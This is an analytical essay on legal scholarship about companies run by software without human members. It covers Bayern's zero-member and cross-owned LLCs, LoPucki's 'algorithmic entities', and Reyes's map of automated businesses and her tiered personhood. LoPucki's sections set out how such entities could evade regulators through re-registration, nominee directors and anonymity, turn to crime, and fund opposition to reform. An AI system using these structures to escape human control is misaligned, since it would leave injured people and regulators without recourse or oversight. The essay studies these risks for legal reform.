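# Carla Reyes, Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki on companies controlled by software

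## Bayern's company without members and LoPucki's warning, 2014 to 2019

Company law in the United States lets people create legal entities and decide, mostly by private agreement, who runs them. Since 2014 a small group of legal scholars has debated whether a founder can use that freedom to put software in charge of a company with no human owner or manager. Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that existing statutes already allow it. Lynn LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepted that software could control a company and warned that such companies could escape human control. Carla Reyes replied in 2021 that the two were describing different kinds of business, and that the law should give each kind a different degree of legal personhood, the status of holding legal rights and duties. The question became a practical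 one in Delaware in 2026, with a proposal for a new type of entity, the artificial intelligence company.

### Why software needs a company

A legal entity is anything the law recognises as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings qualify, as do corporations, partnerships, trusts and government agencies. LoPucki notes that ships, animals and trees do not, and neither does software. A program, however clever, is property. It cannot own anything, and nobody is legally bound to carry out its decisions.

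The limited liability company, or LLC, is an unusually flexible American form of business. Its owners, called members, are generally not liable for its debts, and they write most of its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, explains that one person can run an LLC alone, or its organisers can give it a two-chamber board, an executive and a panel to settle internal disputes. They can also make rights and duties depend on a program's output. Some businesses already pay their owners by a formula that software computes and no human follows in detail, and the result binds everyone because the agreement adopts it.

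The scheme builds on that last point. If an agreement can provide that each owner gets what the program calculates, it can also require the company to do what the program determines. Bayern, Burri and colleagues called this the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017).

Bayern, who teaches law at Florida State University, came to the subject through Bitcoin. Before Bitcoin, a program had no convenient and lawful way to take payment except on behalf of a person or company. Bitcoin let software hold and spend money without a bank. Bayern's example is a network of vending machines. Someone has to install the machines and keep them full, but the controlling program can buy that work just as it buys disk space. It hires a person to stock a machine, verifies that the job is done and pays in bitcoins. With no owner taking profits, the business might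 even charge less than its rivals. Bayern compared it to a non-profit that needs very little manual oversight.

Bitcoin solves the payment problem, but without a legal entity the program still cannot own a machine, lease a spot for it, or sue a supplier who takes the money and delivers nothing. An entity would also give an injured customer something to sue, although the designer remains liable for his own negligence with or without an LLC. Bayern conceded that a selfish developer therefore has little reason to bother forming one.

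### Two ways to remove the humans

In Bayern's original method, the last member leaves the company. For the vending machines, a founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the vending software determines, and transfers the machines and any rights in the software to the LLC. Finally, the founder withdraws. This leaves a memberless LLC, which Bayern calls a zero-member LLC, that owns the machines and contracts with the people who fill them.

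The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model text behind the LLC laws of more than twenty states, lists 90 consecutive days without members as a ground for dissolution. Bayern concluded that this is only a default rule, which a company's operating agreement can change by lengthening the period or abolishing it. The act lists the provisions that an agreement may not change, and he found other grounds for dissolution on that list, such as a member's application to a court over fraud or oppression, but not the 90-day clause. He allowed that the omission might be an oversight. New York's statute supports his reading more clearly, since it sets a limit of 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides.

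Other states are stricter. In Nevada, an LLC that has begun business must have at least one member at all times, subject to an exception in another section, according to FindLaw's *Nevada Revised Statutes § 86.151*. But Bayern needs only one permissive state, because under the internal affairs doctrine the law of the place where a company was formed governs its internal organisation wherever it operates. A founder can form the company in that state and do business in the rest. This is less certain abroad. A 2016 post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog called it unclear how far countries will tolerate novel uses of foreign business forms. Bayern and colleagues report that German lawyers have argued about memberless companies since 1915, and that the prevailing opinion there accepts them only for a transitional period before dissolution.

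Cross-ownership, the other method, avoids the problem of missing members altogether. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, lays it out in four steps:

1. A founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and is the only member of each.
2. Each adopts an operating agreement that hands its decisions to the software.
3. A admits B as a member, and B admits A.
4. The founder withdraws from both.

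Each company now has one member, so the 90-day period never begins. For the vending business, A could own the machines and B could exist only to be A's member. American corporation statutes stop a subsidiary from voting the shares it holds in its parent, because managers could otherwise use circular holdings to entrench themselves. LLC statutes typically have no such rule. Neither A nor B needs to vote in any case, because the agreements already specify who decides.

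Bayern presents all this as a modest step. He claims private-law personhood for software, meaning the basic capacities to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern (2016) writes that autonomous systems are not themselves legal persons, but agreements can let them emulate many of a legal person's private-law rights. The company stays subject to regulation and lawsuits, and the state can still move to dissolve it. A single cooperative human could give a program nearly the same powers by signing whatever it decides. Bayern also compares the company to an LLC with 1,000 members who are strangers to one another and whose agreement requires 990 votes for any change. If 20 members are paid to vote no on everything, at most 980 can vote yes, so no change can pass. Bayern asks what separates that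 LLC, in practice, from one with no members at all.

Bayern's modest argument leaves out constitutional rights, which he treats as a separate matter of interpretation, but the company would still have them. American courts already give business entities protection against unreasonable searches, equal protection of the laws and the right to spend money on political campaigns. LoPucki counts all of these among the rights that software would exercise once it controlled an entity.

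### Scherer's objection and Bayern's reply

Matthew Scherer has been the main critic of the legal argument for the memberless LLC. In blog posts from 2017, which LoPucki cites, he argued that such a company can exist only briefly under both New York law and the uniform act. By Bayern's account, much of the case in Scherer (2018), *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, rests on how the statutes define their terms. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so an LLC that loses its last member stops being an LLC. The uniform act refers to member-managed and manager-managed companies, which seems to exclude one managed by software. Scherer also argues that courts would reject the result as absurd even if the literal text allowed it.

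Bayern answers the textual points one at a time, and mostly well. New York's definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and the same statute describes conditions in which a company without members survives. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC fits one of its two categories. The act also lets founders register an LLC before it has any members, as does Virginia, which sets no default time limit. Dissolution opens a winding-up period, possibly lasting years, during which the company still exists and can hold property and go to court.

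Those registration provisions exist for "shelf" companies, which sit unused until someone wants one. Bayern admits that a shelf company differs from a business that runs itself, and his essay cites no court decision letting an operating LLC continue indefinitely without members. His argument from the text is good, but courts have yet to test it.

Bayern answers the charge of absurdity with an example. A robot controls an LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours find out who the owner is. Bayern asks what they would sue for, and whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money. By the time anyone objects, the company may have made thousands of transactions, and undoing them would hurt people who did nothing wrong. He also points out that lawyers once thought the one-person company strange too. The example is a good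 answer to neighbours and sellers but a weaker one to the state, which by his own account can bring an action to dissolve the company without a personal grievance.

Bayern also has a blunter fallback argument. Operating agreements are private, so outsiders would rarely learn that a company had no members, and a dishonest founder could name a false member. This affects the odds of enforcement but not what the law permits. LoPucki is most alarmed by this secrecy.

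### LoPucki's algorithmic entities

LoPucki, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, agreed with Scherer on one point, calling it questionable whether either statute lets an LLC exist without members. But he accepted cross-ownership, in which two LLCs are each other's only members. Such a pair, which he named a "dyad", satisfies a rule that every company must have a member, so the method should work in nearly every American state.

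He defines an algorithmic entity as one in which software makes the decisions without human participation and no human, including the software's author, can modify that software. This excludes a company whose founder can still patch the code, but a company with human directors can qualify if they take orders from the software and have no way to control it.

LoPucki thinks that combining an algorithm with an entity creates a danger that neither presents alone. For example, a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom may not need a company to commit the crime or collect the bitcoins. But without a legal identity, it cannot spend the proceeds on an office lease, open a bank account or sue a debtor. It could pose as a human, but that is fraud, and it could always be exposed. A company would give it a lawful, familiar identity, and nobody finds it odd when different people speak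 for a company.

Bayern had argued that removing the last human adds little, since a willing collaborator can already lend a program legal powers. LoPucki disagrees for three reasons. Even a very lax human controller stops somewhere, while software without sympathy, unless someone programs it in, does not. Prison and social pressure work on people and have no purchase on a program. And software is easy to copy. A new company costs as little as seventy dollars in some places and takes as little as an hour in others, though Delaware charges $1,000 for the one-hour service. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each 90 percent likely to ban algorithmic entities. An entity with a copy in each can expect one copy to survive. (If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 65 percent.)

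LoPucki's claim about deterrence is weaker than it first looks. He says that nothing could deter such an entity from its goals, but concedes that threats could steer it away from particular means of pursuing them. The law mostly punishes means, and a vending company that loses its machines every time it breaks a rule has a reason to follow the rules, whatever its goals.

He then describes three obstacles to controlling these entities. The dispersion problem is that software can control almost any kind of entity. Bayern had thought corporations unsuitable because their boards must consist of human beings. LoPucki formed a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, with a certificate providing that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware issued the charter and still listed the corporation in good standing in August 2017. A filing office's acceptance is weaker evidence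 than a court's ruling, and the experiment tested only whether a corporation needs a human director. He also surveyed eight foreign jurisdictions, from Germany to the Cayman Islands. None allows a company without members, but all eight allow another company to be the controlling member. Where the law requires a human representative, nominee directors will usually follow instructions. The busiest nominees have each held more than 4,000 directorships.

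The second obstacle is that a company can change the law that governs its structure by re-registering elsewhere, without moving its operations. For example, it can merge into a company abroad, or sell its assets to one and dissolve. Six of the eight jurisdictions, all but China and Japan, let companies both enter and leave by at least one such method. Physical property stays within reach of the local government, as LoPucki acknowledges, so the vending machines are easier to police than a business that exists only online.

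Companies controlled by software would also be hard to detect, because a government that cannot tell which human controls a company cannot tell whether any human does. When LoPucki wrote, probably no American state made companies disclose their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them. He cites an experiment in which J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries that set up companies for clients. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all.

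### From company law to human survival

LoPucki's article ends with a concern about the survival of the human race. He predicts that people will launch algorithmic entities once the technology allows, whether for terrorism, philanthropy, curiosity or to avoid liability. The entities will do best at crime, where having no body to arrest is an advantage. They will grow rich as software comes to far exceed human ability. And because the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that corporations may spend money to influence elections, they could fight the laws that would restrain them.

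The company-law stages of this argument have detailed support. The stages about AI rest mostly on warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, and on a survey of 170 experts, 31 percent of whom expected human-level AI to turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. LoPucki's prediction that the entities would turn to crime is based on comparative advantage, not on any actual case. His largest assumption, which he states openly, is that governments will not regulate algorithms directly. He says they might manage it, but assumes for the purposes of the article that they won't. The gap in company law would matter far less if they did. Without such regulation, closing the gap would still leave dangerous software at large, though cut off from banks, courts and legitimate trade. LoPucki thinks cutting it off would be worth a good deal, and much of his case for reform depends on that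 judgment.

LoPucki's evidence on nominee directors also supports Bayern's argument more than he admits. If thousands of people can be hired to follow orders as directors, a rule that every company must have a human member or director would stop very little. The important question would be whether anyone could trace the person or software giving the orders.

LoPucki therefore asks for much more than an amendment to the LLC acts: direct regulation of artificial general intelligence, a ban on algorithmic control of entities, disclosure of every entity's beneficial owners, and real-time international tracing of money. He doubts that any of this can happen while states and countries compete to sell company registrations by offering lighter rules, a rivalry known as charter competition. Such sales brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A government that tightens its rules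 loses customers to one that does not, and the companies it wanted to control carry on under the other government's law. Effective reform therefore requires governments to stop competing for registrations, which he considers almost impossible.

Bayern had relied on the same fact, since his method needed only one permissive state. In 2015 he wrote that legislatures could easily amend the LLC acts if they disliked the result, a remark LoPucki quotes as an example of wishful thinking. By November 2019 Bayern was saying that only a fundamental overhaul of business law would prevent autonomous entities, which is close to LoPucki's view of the difficulty. The two never properly debated whether anyone should want to prevent them. Bayern quotes the line about human survival, calls it "honest horror", and leaves the benefits and dangers for another time.

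## Reyes's map of automated businesses, 2019 to 2021

Carla Reyes, a scholar of business law and technology at Southern Methodist University, started from businesses that already existed, whereas Bayern's vending company and LoPucki's criminal software were imaginary. Most of the unusual ones run on blockchains, which are transaction records that many computers maintain jointly with no central administrator. Reyes practised law in the blockchain industry before she taught, according to her profile at SMU Dedman School of Law.

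### A trust instead of an LLC

*If Rockefeller Were a Coder* (Reyes 2019) starts with a theft from The DAO, a venture-capital fund that opened on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. The fund was the first famous decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, a group or business whose rules run as code on a blockchain. Investors paid $168 million for tokens that let them vote on where the money would go. On 17 June that year, before the fund had made any investments, one token holder exploited a flaw in the code and took $55 million.

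Nobody seemed to have formed a legal entity for The DAO, so lawyers began asking who was liable. One answer was that every investor was. When two or more people carry on a business for profit as co-owners, American law treats them as a partnership even if they never meant to form one, and each partner is personally liable for all of its debts.

Reyes accepts that The DAO was a classic accidental partnership but objects to applying the rule everywhere. Under that rule, someone who holds bitcoin only to buy things could be a partner in the Bitcoin network, and so could its anonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, who released the software for anyone to use. If one person sets up a program to manage other people's assets, there may be no partnership, because a partnership needs at least two people. Forming a corporation or an LLC would limit liability, but a developer whose only worry is a lawsuit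 over coding mistakes gains little from one and may not bother with the paperwork. Reyes was still working on the partnership risk six years later, when *The Contractarian Joint Venture* (Reyes and Hurt, 2025) returned to the choice of legal form for DAOs.

Her alternative in 2019 was the business trust, in which trustees hold and manage property for the benefit of others. John D. Rockefeller used one in 1882 to run his oil companies as a single business. The corporation statutes of the time capped a company's capital, generally limited its life to 25 years and restricted business outside its home state. A business trust has limited liability, perpetual existence and legal personhood. It rests on the common law of contract, so it can exist without a state filing.

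This is the main difference from Bayern's scheme, which needs a human founder to set up the LLC. Reyes argues that some DAOs already fit the definition of a business trust and need no human incorporator to give them personhood. (Some states do require trusts to register, and there she allows that a founder could file the papers, as in Bayern's method.)

Doing without a filing would worsen a problem LoPucki raised. He complained that governments could not tell who controlled a registered company, and a common-law trust need not appear on a register at all. The history Reyes tells also has an awkward sequel, in which states drew businesses away from trusts by loosening their corporation laws. By 1901, two-thirds of American firms with at least $10 million in capital had incorporated in New Jersey, in an early round of the charter competition LoPucki blames for the whole problem.

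### Three groups and six categories

Legal scholars had debated for years whether a business with no people in it could become a legal entity, but Reyes noticed that none of them had named an entrepreneur who was trying to create one. In *Autonomous Business Reality* (2021), she therefore places thirteen examples of automation in business on a map with two axes.

One axis of Reyes's map is operational automation, the use of technology to do a business's routine work. The other is managerial automation, the use of technology to do some of its internal management. A business can have one without the other. For example, a bank that offers automated investment advice has automated an entire service without changing its management. Where a business falls on the map is a matter of judgment, and Reyes says that her diagrams follow no scale or formula.

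She finds five combinations among real businesses, adds LoPucki's algorithmic entities as a sixth, and sorts the six into three groups.

| Group | Category | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Plus business | 1. Primarily Operationally Automated | Directors, executives and managers run the company as before | Amazon's warehouse robots |
| Traditional Plus business | 2. Managerial Automation Light | Directors and executives stay, but software does some of the work of middle managers | Uber's dispatching |
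| Distributed Business Entity | 3. Autonomous Mediating Hierarchy | Owners make the main decisions themselves, with no managers below them | MakerDAO, Dash |
| Distributed Business Entity | 4. Mostly Autonomous | There are no owners, but people still make some choices and do some of the work | The Plantoid sculptures |
| Autonomous Entity | 5. Fully Autonomous | There are no owners or managers, but people maintain the code | Metronome |
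| Autonomous Entity | 6. Algorithmic Entities | Nothing after the launch | None found |

Amazon could replace its robots with workers without necessarily changing its management. Uber goes a little further, because its software matches drivers with riders, which used to be a dispatcher's job, and its app tracks where the drivers are and what they are doing. But Uber still has a board of directors at the top. Reyes cites Uber against writers who predicted that platforms would do away with corporate hierarchy, since the best-known platforms belong to very hierarchical corporations.

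The third category is named after a theory of the corporation as a "mediating hierarchy", a structure that stops contributors to a business from shirking or taking too much. In this category, code does that job. The most detailed example is Dash, a cryptocurrency. Anyone who commits 1,000 units of the currency can run a "masternode", a computer that validates transactions. Masternodes receive 45 percent of each block reward, the payment for adding a batch of transactions to the record. The miner who adds the batch gets another 45 percent, and the last 10 percent goes into a development fund. Anyone can propose a project for the fund to support, the masternode owners vote, and the code pays for the projects they approve.

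Dash has a legal structure in addition to its code. A New Zealand trust owns the Delaware corporation that employs the core developers. The masternode owners elect "trust protectors", who appoint the trustee and elect the corporation's board. Dash therefore has many offices for humans to fill, even though it is well towards the automated end of the map.

Reyes added MakerDAO to the list a few months later, in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021). MakerDAO manages DAI, a stablecoin (a digital currency designed to keep a steady value).

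A Plantoid is a metal sculpture of a plant linked to a DAO. A passer-by who likes it can send it cryptocurrency, and it responds with a mechanical dance or a light show. Once it has collected enough, its code opens a call for artists to propose a new Plantoid. People choose the winning design and build it. Reyes classifies the business as ownerless because the money goes to the DAO and no human owns the sculpture.

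It is less clear whether the Plantoid is ownerless in law. Its creators said that it had no legal personality. In her 2019 article, Reyes pointed out that the contributing artists, who earn royalties from the continuing enterprise, might count as partners. If a court agreed, the Plantoid would have owners, and they would be personally liable, even though its code has no place for an owner.

Metronome sells a digital token called MET. An algorithm sets the price, and smart contracts, which are programs that act automatically under set conditions, sell the tokens and keep the proceeds. Metronome has no human owners or managers, but a team still updates the software, so the label "Fully Autonomous" somewhat overstates its independence.

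That maintenance keeps Metronome out of the sixth category, because LoPucki's definition requires that no human can modify the software. Reyes doubted that such businesses would appear soon, because complicated programs need people to patch them. This was an observation about the software of 2021, not about company law. Once software can repair itself, a founder has much less reason to let a human modify it.

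Some of the blockchain examples have fared better than others. The DAO was gone long before Reyes mapped it, although two Delaware LLCs with similar aims, the LAO and MetaCartel Ventures, appeared in late 2019. MakerDAO renamed itself Sky in 2024. In mid-2021, by Reyes's figures, the Dash currency had a total market value of more than $1.6 billion, DAI about $1 billion and MET $39 million. Reyes has less evidence for the more automated categories: a series of artworks for category four, one small currency for category five, and only a definition for category six.

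### Why automation is not the point

Reyes built the map to support a claim about law. She borrows a test from Ryan Calo, a scholar of law and technology, who calls a technology exceptional if its arrival in ordinary life would require systematic changes to the law, either to preserve an existing balance of values or to deliberately displace it. She argues that automation by itself fails this test, because ordinary companies automate all the time and company law handles it.

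Reyes thinks a change in who governs might pass. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described how shareholders owned large American corporations while professional managers controlled them, and this separation has been a concern in corporate law ever since. Traditional Plus businesses keep it fully in place. In a business like Dash, the owners make the decisions themselves. Reyes describes the far end of the map as a complete collapse of ownership and control, since no owner is left to exercise control.

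Reyes's best argument is that ordinary companies could make much of the same change without new technology. A corporation could make it easier for shareholders to nominate directors, reserve a board seat for a minority shareholder, or abolish the board. If a company can move towards owner control with paper ballots, code is only one way to make that move, and a law aimed at the code would not address the shift in control.

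But her scale combines two different changes. Between categories one and three, owners gain power, and after that they disappear. Calling both a collapse of ownership and control makes them look like stages of one process, but having investors vote on every project is nearly the opposite of having no investors. The thesis is a good reply to the enthusiasts for platforms. It is a much weaker reply to LoPucki, who is worried only about the disappearance of human control, not about how much of the work is automatic.

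Reyes offers LoPucki a partial answer, which is to enforce rules with the same technology. A company called Securitize issues digital tokens that represent investments and writes legal restrictions into them. If investors have agreed to hold their shares for twelve months, the code blocks any earlier transfer. She concedes that Autonomous Entities have no investors and no use for this service, but thinks similar tools could automate their compliance with other laws. That could work for a business that adopts the tools, but in LoPucki's worst case the business avoids them, and a regulator would have to find it before imposing anything on it.

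### Do Bayern and LoPucki describe different businesses?

Reyes gave two accounts of the debate in 2021. In *Autonomous Business Reality* she wrote that Bayern and LoPucki both assumed that no humans remained in the business. In *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, dated December 2021, she argued that they had different businesses in mind. Bayern's analysis centres on Distributed Business Entities, and LoPucki's on the sixth category alone. On this reading, Bayern saw few drawbacks and LoPucki an existential risk largely because they were considering different kinds of business. The distinction also leads to her proposal to give each group its own measure of legal personhood.

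Reyes is plainly right to place LoPucki in the sixth category, since she built it from his definition. She places Bayern by elimination. An LLC without members is not a Traditional Plus business, and Bayern accepts that people may have to maintain the code or provide services offline, which seems to rule out the sixth category. She allows that his argument might apply to the fifth, but few such businesses exist, and he called his own futuristic examples "fanciful".

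Bayern's text does not support so narrow a reading, because he said that he meant "autonomous systems" broadly, from a program that runs vending machines to a future robot that passes the Turing test by conversing as well as a person. He added that little of his legal argument depended on what the system could do. Reyes quotes this passage in a footnote. The broad reading also fits Bayern's method, since an operating agreement that requires a company to follow a program's output works the same way whether the program is simple or sophisticated, and whether or not anyone can still patch it. The method therefore covers LoPucki's entities as well as the others.

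Reyes puts Bayern in category three, but his main example doesn't fit well there either, because owners run the businesses in that category and a memberless LLC has no owners. Category four is closer, because the vending program hires people to fill its machines much as a Plantoid commissions artists. The fit is still imperfect, since people choose the winning Plantoid design while Bayern's software makes its own decisions. In his other method, two LLCs own each other, so each has an owner, but not a human who could vote as Dash's masternode owners do. If nobody can alter the vending software, the company exactly meets LoPucki's definition of an algorithmic entity.

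So Bayern and LoPucki were describing overlapping sets of businesses with very different examples in mind. Bayern pictured a program restocking vending machines, while LoPucki pictured software far more capable than any human. This explains much of the difference in tone, and Reyes deserves credit for seeing it. But the two men also disagree about one case, the company whose software no human can change. Bayern thinks losing the last human matters little, while LoPucki thinks it matters a great deal.

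## How much legal personhood Reyes would grant, late 2021

Until 2021 Reyes had written about the legal forms open to automated businesses without saying what rights they should have. She takes a position in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, noting in a footnote that she had deferred doing so "until now". She would give the most personhood to businesses that people govern directly through code, somewhat less to ordinary corporations, and the least to businesses that run without people.

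The article opens with a story that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986. Rupert Personless and his partners set up a corporation to make widgets. It grows, hires workers and sells shares to the public, but later buys back all its shares, fires every employee and hands management to computers. Its legal position hardly changes. It can still enforce its contracts, and it keeps giving money to local charities and friendly political candidates. Corporate law scholars often dismiss the story as implausible. Reyes thinks that blockchain and machine learning have made it nearly real, so the question of whether the law should treat a company with nobody in it the same as one that people run at every level now needs an answer.

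### Deriving the three measures

Two groups of scholars had each worked on half of this problem and rarely read each other's work. One group asked when an AI system should count as a person. Lawrence Solum, writing in 1992, looked to capacities such as acting intentionally and with self-consciousness. The software of 2021 was far from self-conscious, so some scholars concluded that it was property. Others, thinking mainly of sociable robots, favoured a partial status, because people respond to such machines as if they were alive and may need protection from them. Reyes calls such a system a hybrid social person. She thinks scholars had neglected a possibility between property and the hybrid social person, an AI system that serves as a conduit for people acting together.

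The other group studies corporations, which have claimed rights under the US Constitution since 1809, although the Constitution never mentions them. One theory treats a corporation as a creation of the state, which the state may regulate as it likes. The aggregate theory treats it as an association of its owners, who keep their own rights when they act together. The real entity theory treats it as an actor with its own presence in society, independent of its owners. The Supreme Court has moved between these theories without settling on one.

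Reyes matches the views of AI with the theories of the corporation:

| Group | The AI system is | The corporation is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Plus business | Property | A real entity and a creation of the state | Restricted Personhood |
| Distributed Business Entity | A conduit for people | An aggregate of people and a real entity | Full Personhood |
| Autonomous Entity | A hybrid social person | A creation of the state | Limited Personhood |

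Amazon owns its warehouse robots just as it owns its packaging, so the robots do not change what kind of company it is. Amazon keeps the rights corporations already have. Reyes calls these rights restricted because they fall short of a human being's. For example, the Supreme Court held in 1906 that corporations have no right against self-incrimination.

The owners of a business like Dash vote on its spending. Shareholders in a large public company seldom have that much say, so critics object when the company claims rights on their behalf. That objection is weaker against Dash. Reyes concludes that its owners should keep their rights when they act through a company, and that Dash's personhood might come closer to a human being's. But she does not name any right that Dash would have and Amazon would not. Her April 2021 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach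 Us About Legal Personhood?*, refers to "fuller" rights, which fits her argument better than "full".

An Autonomous Entity has no owners or managers from whom it could derive rights. Before the state registers it, its code is only somebody's property. Reyes therefore treats it as purely a creation of the state, and would grant it only enough personhood to protect people from it and to stop people from abusing the legal form.

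The objections below to this scheme come from comparing her article with her other work and with LoPucki's, not from any published reply. Two steps in the derivation look weak. The first is Reyes's claim that Distributed Business Entities depend little on the state because their technology already supplies limited liability, locked-in capital and perpetual existence. Code can lock up money and keep running, but it cannot stop an injured stranger from suing the token holders. Reyes had described The DAO as an accidental partnership whose investors were personally liable. Reyes and Hurt later opened an article with entrepreneurs who formed no entity and tried to limit their liability through software alone.

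The other weak step in Reyes's argument concerns Autonomous Entities. She classes Amazon as a real entity partly because society reacts to it as an actor in its own right, and she classes an Autonomous Entity as a hybrid social person because society would react to it in much the same way. If public reaction makes Amazon a real entity, it should do the same for a well-known company run by code. The same theories would then apply to both, and both would get the same degree of personhood. The real difference is that Amazon has people in it. That may be reason enough to treat the two differently, but it doesn't depend on the theories.

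### The widgets that injure people

Reyes illustrates Limited Personhood with an Autonomous Entity whose widgets injure consumers. If the law did not recognise the business, the consumers would have to find whoever wrote or launched the code, who may have done so years earlier. Limited Personhood lets them sue the business itself. The business must also be able to own property, so that it can pay them, and to buy materials, so that it can make widgets. Limited Personhood therefore cannot be much narrower than the private-law personhood that Bayern had claimed for software.

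Reyes adds that if the business did not do enough to meet the formal requirements of corporate law, the law might refuse to recognise it and treat it as the property of its developers. The consumers could then pursue the developers. She hopes this threat would discourage people from using an Autonomous Entity to avoid liability for harm they expect to cause.

The threat of personal liability may not deter the people it is aimed at. Suppose the company has $50,000 and its victims have suffered $2 million in injuries. If the developer filed the right papers, the victims can collect the $50,000, plus whatever they can win by proving that he was personally at fault. If he didn't, they may also be able to reach his savings. A founder who plans to do harm therefore has a strong reason to file. LoPucki lists avoiding liability among the motives for launching such a company. The founder gives the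 program a general goal, such as maximising financial return, and lets it choose the methods, and prosecutors may then be unable to prove that he intended any crime. Requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital would address the problem more directly, but Reyes proposes neither.

The condition also fits poorly with her earlier work. In 2019 she recommended the business trust partly because it can exist without a state filing. Such a business has few formalities to break.

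### Agreements and disagreements with Bayern

Reyes and Bayern both accept that a business run by code can already become a legal entity. Reyes repeats her earlier view that automation alone does not require new business-entity law. She wants statutes to define the activity they cover and apply regardless of the tools people use. She does not think this principle, usually called technology neutrality, requires identical rules for everyone. A rule for companies that no human governs could be neutral, since it need not mention software.

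Reyes disagrees with Bayern about constitutional rights, which he had set aside. She thinks they matter because a company that gains legal personhood under current law can claim many of them, including political speech. She also objects that earlier writers, including Bayern and LoPucki, assumed that automated companies would receive the usual corporate rights and powers. Bayern's LLC depends on that assumption because it gets its powers by being an LLC like any other.

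Some critics expected courts to block Bayern's method on the ground that law exists to promote human rights rather than nonhuman ones, and Bayern answered them in 2019. Reyes makes a similar idea the purpose of Limited Personhood. Her Autonomous Entity would have legal capacities because people need it to have them.

Reyes places Bayern's work among Distributed Business Entities, the group to which she would grant Full Personhood. Oddly, this would give his memberless vending company more rights than Amazon, although he asked only for basic capacities for it. Classifying the company as an Autonomous Entity would avoid this, and Reyes and Bayern would then nearly agree about what it could do.

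The Plantoid raises the same difficulty within her own map. It has no owners, yet it belongs to a category that receives Full Personhood because owners participate. Reyes could reply that people still choose the artists and build the sculptures, and that participation matters more than ownership. But customers and contractors also take part in Amazon's business, and she does not say how much participation is enough.

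### Agreements and disagreements with LoPucki

Reyes is closer to LoPucki on entities without people, since both think the absence of humans justifies different legal treatment. He would prohibit software from controlling entities, while she would allow it but give the entity few rights.

They disagree about how soon the problem will arrive, because Reyes thought programs would still need people to patch them, a reason that AI agents have weakened since 2021. Her larger complaint is that lawmakers who do not understand a technology write rules "for problems that do not exist". In the footnote to that remark, she cites LoPucki's article, including the pages where he sets out his four legal changes. She fears that such rules burden industry needlessly. She had earlier criticised regulators who saw blockchain only as a payment system and so threatened its other uses.

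The complaint fits LoPucki's proposal to ban algorithmic entities better than his proposals to make companies disclose their human owners and have governments trace money across borders. In 2021 nobody had found an algorithmic entity to ban. The other two reforms would be useful even if no program ever controlled a company, because people were already hiding behind companies. LoPucki reports that in 2016 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, called American safeguards against the misuse of legal entities "inadequate".

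He also argues for acting before the entities exist, because profitable ones could fund opposition to reform, probably anonymously. He thinks that if governments do not fix the system in time, they probably cannot fix it at all. Reyes's advice to study the technology first is sensible if lawmakers can make up for a late start, but she does not answer his argument that they might be unable to.

### Who would apply the scheme, and to whom?

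A business can change category under Reyes's scheme without notifying anyone. In Bayern's method, the founder withdraws from a working company, which may leave it without a human decision-maker. Its rights should then shrink immediately, but Reyes does not say whether a registrar, a regulator or a judge would decide this. A court could decide after an accident, just as courts decide after the event whether people were partners. That would work for the injured consumers, but it would be much less useful against a company that spends money on an election and draws attention only afterwards.

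Reyes suggests that lawmakers could offer extra rights to corporations that give their owners more direct control, but this would also create an incentive to cheat. A company run by software could give a few hundred people voting tokens too weak to change anything and then apply for Full Personhood. To catch this, an official would have to look at how the business actually makes decisions, not at its documents.

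The official would first have to find the business. An earlier experiment by J.C. Sharman, which LoPucki also describes, shows how hard that can be. Sharman formed a Nevada corporation with a hired director and hired shareholders, and his name appeared nowhere on the incorporation documents. One of the five largest American banks gave the company an online account, asking only for an unnotarised scan of his driver's licence, which showed an old address. A program with a human helper could try the same thing, and its company would look like an ordinary corporation.

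Under Limited Personhood, consumers could still sue a company that hid that software controlled it, because they don't need to know what runs a company to sue it. But the limits on the company's rights would not work, because a court will treat a company as ordinary until someone shows that it isn't. Ordinary corporations can already be sued, so Limited Personhood would add little in the cases that worry LoPucki.

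A similar problem is that a company graded as limited in one place could re-register in another state or country that gives every company the same rights. Reyes recognises that charter competition seems to be LoPucki's chief concern, but she doesn't answer it in her article. Her scheme might even give states a new way to compete, since a state could attract companies by granting Full Personhood generously.

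American constitutional law may be the hardest obstacle. Reyes ends by asking whether a system of extra rights for better governance would survive a challenge under the Supreme Court's decisions. Adding rights is easier because a legislature can create some by statute, but it cannot remove rights that the Court has found in the Constitution that way. Limited Personhood would therefore require the Court to agree that those rights depend on having people in the company.

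Some decisions help Reyes's argument. In *Hobby Lobby* (2014) the Court protected a company's religious exercise in order to protect the people who owned and controlled it, and an Autonomous Entity has no such people. The cases on speech are less helpful. In *Bellotti* (1978) the Court focused on the nature of the speech rather than on the speaker being a corporation. Reyes also quotes the legal scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah, who reads both sides in *Citizens United* as treating corporations as independent of their shareholders. If the Court does see them that way, a company that loses its last shareholder may keep its right to speak.

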